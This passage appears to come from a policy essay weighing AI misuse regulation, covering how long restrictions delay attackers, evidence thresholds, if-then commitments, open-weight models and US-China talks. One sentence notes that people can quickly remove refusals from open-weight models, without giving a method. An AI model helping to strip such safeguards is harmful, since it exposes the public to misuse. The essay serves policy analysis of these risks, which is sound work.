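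Between these extremes, a rule delays attackers. Suppose that regulated companies keep a dangerous ability from attackers for six months, until a foreign open-weight model offers it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought that AI able to match virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. If the restriction removed all of that added risk for six months, it would prevent at least 600 expected deaths. After the foreign model's release, the risk would be the same as if there had been no restriction, unless defenders had used the delay to prepare.

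On the same assumptions, delaying an ability by one week would avoid only about 23 expected deaths, which may not justify an expensive restriction. Regulators therefore need to know how far ahead of the alternatives a model is, as well as how dangerous it is. None of the state laws specifically requires companies to disclose that lead, although governments could estimate it by testing open-weight models themselves.

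### Should regulators wait for proof?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before every regulation leads governments to neglect some risks. They compare AI to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more research to delay regulation. They think governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

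The comparison with tobacco supports only part of the case for regulation. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the companies were resisting existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI has made a biological catastrophe more likely. The history of tobacco is a good warning against trusting an industry's doubts, but it does not show how governments should act when the evidence really is weak.

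Timing is a better argument for acting early. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. Open-weight models are roughly half a year behind closed ones. If legislators waited until a frontier model first showed a dangerous ability, even a law they passed immediately would, with the same 18-month delay, take effect about a year after attackers could download an equivalent model.

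Waiting for proof may therefore mean waiting for an attack, as Özcan and colleagues also warn. This justifies collecting evidence early and preparing powers that a government may need later, but not imposing every restriction in advance, because the same argument could support banning almost any new technology. When there is less evidence, it matters more that a measure imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

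**Conditional rules** are meant to avoid both mistakes by specifying in advance what a test result will trigger. Holden Karnofsky develops the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about when models will be able to do this can still agree on the rule. The capability levels that companies set for themselves work this way, but a law could stop companies from changing the conditions when a profitable model meets them.

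It is difficult to choose the condition that should trigger stronger safeguards. A law could require them only if a trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI. But Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so a similar trial would probably miss an effect of that size. The law could instead require developers to rule out an uplift above some limit. The 95% confidence interval in Active Site's trial ended at 2.62, so the mid-2025 models would have passed with a limit of three but failed with a limit of two.

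Regulators who wait for proof of danger leave the public exposed while researchers are uncertain, but those who require proof of safety may restrict a harmless model because a trial was too small. A sensible compromise would be to require proof of safety for decisions that cannot be reversed, such as publishing weights, and to restrict hosted models only on proof of danger. Independent researchers should run the tests, since a developer could otherwise pass by designing an easy one.

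A conditional rule can also set when a restriction ends. Lawmakers could let a limit on publishing the weights of domestic models lapse automatically once foreign developers published an equally dangerous model. This would make them less likely to keep an expensive rule after it had stopped working.

### Restraint and openness

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose sweeping restrictions because they doubt extinction forecasts, and would concentrate instead on preventing harmful acts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the user is selling software or trying to steal a password. The recipient's email provider can see the sender and the links, so it is better placed to stop an attack.

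They also warn that a policy of keeping AI away from attackers depends on very few points of control, so a single leak could defeat it. Spreading defences among many institutions is more robust, and would work whether an attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. It also avoids burdening legitimate users with a restriction that attackers can get around.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest on ordinary hacking, where companies can install fixes and filters fairly quickly. It is much less convincing on an engineered epidemic, because vaccines and surveillance take longer to prepare and a single failure could be catastrophic. However, the value of restricting models depends on how much time the restriction gains, so a government that adopted one would still need the defences they recommend. They also support measures that help governments learn about risks, including incident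 reporting and whistleblower protection.

Defenders of open models add that regulation can entrench the largest companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in December 2026 that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. He wants one consistent national standard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His group estimates that overriding the state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

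The argument that regulation entrenches incumbents is weak against current state laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is much stronger against licensing, since an incumbent has the money to wait for approval and may help write the standards that newcomers have to meet.

Limits on publishing model weights might also push users towards foreign models. If American companies stopped releasing capable weights, universities and startups would probably download more Chinese ones, and the United States would lose influence over the tools they use. This is a serious argument about research and competition, but the effect on attackers would be smaller, since people can quickly remove the refusals from either country's models.

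### Could talks with China close the gap?

An agreement with China could do more about foreign open-weight models than any of these domestic laws, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before leaving for Trump's November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents.

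An incident channel could help both countries respond to an attack, and shared testing methods might lead Chinese developers to examine models more carefully before release. But Bessent mentioned no limit on publishing weights. After the meeting he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though the governments' written statements did not include this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such an understanding would be valuable in a crisis between the two armed forces, but it would not stop a terrorist from downloading a model.

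Under a useful agreement on misuse, both governments would require their developers to test new models and withhold the weights of any that exceeded an agreed level of danger. Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, where countries can hide missiles, because a public release is visible to everyone and either government could test the model. Neither government could easily detect weights that the other had passed privately to a sponsored group, so the agreement would work best against lone individuals and terrorist groups that rely on public downloads.

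China would probably give up more than the United States under such an agreement, because its companies have used free model weights to attract users abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to hosted models. China might want access to advanced chips in return. But Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress are pursuing a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

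Rival states have agreed on measures against terrorism before. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council, including China and the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries have implemented it unevenly, but it is a better precedent than a ban on weapons that governments want for themselves. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

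A deal between two countries would also leave out developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral. The two governments could press other countries to join, and could require their own cloud companies and download websites to refuse models that had not passed the tests. They would have to do this before a dangerous open-weight model appeared.
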